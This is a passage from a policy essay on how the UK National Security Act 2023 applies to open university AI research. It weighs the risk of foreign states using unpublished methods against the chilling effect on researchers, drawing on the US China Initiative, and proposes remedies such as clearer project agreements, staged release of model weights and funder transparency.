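Section 2 does not protect some of the most valuable AI research in British universities. A foreign state can use a published method funded by British taxpayers to train a military model. The law also gives the least protection to groups that share the most work, since their habit of publishing undermines any claim that they were expected to keep a secret.

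The usual defence of open research is that it is meant to be published. Publication lets British companies and scientists use the method too, helps other researchers find mistakes in it, and attracts students and collaborators to the group. A law against giving public papers to foreign officials would also be impossible to enforce, because the officials could download them.

This answer works well for published research, but less well for the months before publication. A state that gets a method three months early has a lead the authors did not intend, and section 2 may not apply because the authors valued credit more than money. In most cases that lead is too small to justify an offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years. It would matter more if the material was dangerous, but then section 1 might apply. In April 2024 the government said in *Government to launch new consultation to protect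 UK universities from security threats* that an internal review had found foreign states targeting sensitive research. That finding supports better security in some laboratories, but it does not show that the criminal law should cover open work.

### The complaint that the law deters and stigmatises

The opposite complaint is that researchers will avoid lawful work because they cannot tell where the offences begin. Hall accepts that prosecutions based on uncertain definitions could "taint and chill" academic research, among other freedoms. He also warns that the powers might make people doubt whether ordinary relations with foreign nationals are lawful. But in a footnote he cites a warning by David Omand, a former head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, that a chilling effect does not deserve much weight just because "agile minds" can imagine one.

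Hall's comparison with the American "China Initiative" gives this concern some support. The US Justice Department began the programme in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, but several of its best-known cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese posts or funding rather than stolen secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology four months later. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

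The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around that time. Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The team also found that departures of such scientists had been rising for years and sped up after 2018. The survey probably attracted people who were already worried, and the pandemic and wider hostility between the two countries may explain some of the departures. The survey is still good evidence that many innocent researchers were afraid.

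Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the programme, said he had seen no sign that prejudice had influenced its cases. He accepted that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. British officials can fairly reply that the 2023 Act names no country and that the Attorney General must consent to espionage charges. The head of MI5 said in a joint address with the head of the FBI in July 2022 that almost 150,000 Chinese students were at UK universities, and that this was "in almost all cases" good for them and for Britain.

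These replies have limits, because a law can be neutral between countries while most of the warnings about it concern one of them, and a researcher of Chinese descent may lose a collaboration long before any prosecutor looks at the facts. But no comparable survey appears to have measured the Act's effect on researchers in Britain, and no series of failed prosecutions of academics has followed it. The American evidence shows what could happen in Britain if police began to treat ordinary links with China as suspicious.

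### Possible remedies

The cheapest improvement would be to give students and visitors clearer terms. A one-page agreement at the start of a project could set out who may release the code, weights and unpublished results, and what each person may keep when they leave. This would settle most arguments about consent and let people know the rules before they made a mistake. But requiring students to sign over everything they invent would take away rights they now have, mainly to make a rare prosecution easier. It would be fairer to limit that requirement to named projects with a sponsor or a real security risk.

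Staged release could help protect model weights. A group might first give the weights to a few partners under confidentiality agreements, test them for dangerous abilities, and publish them on a fixed date. Until then, the restrictions would make it easier to show that the weights were secret and that the group would be expected to protect them. The restrictions would not give commercial value to weights that had none, and the delay would hold up honest researchers as well as foreign states. For most university models, the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits.

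Better information about funders would address the problem the MI5 alert exposed. Wonkhe suggests that the monitoring of overseas funding in the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023, which was not in force at the time of the alert, might have produced useful data, although Parliament designed it for another purpose. The government's Research Collaboration Advice Team already advises researchers on the security risks of particular collaborations, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance*. Naming a suspect funder is also fairer than expecting academics to be wary of a whole country, provided the government has good evidence and corrects its mistakes.

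Universities could reduce the risk of profiling by applying the same checks to everyone on a sensitive project, whatever their nationality. The government could help by publishing the figures Hall has called for, including data on nationality, which he says may matter as much as ethnicity. Without them, neither Chinese researchers nor the new independent reviewer, Rupert Jones, can easily show whether the police are using the Act evenly.
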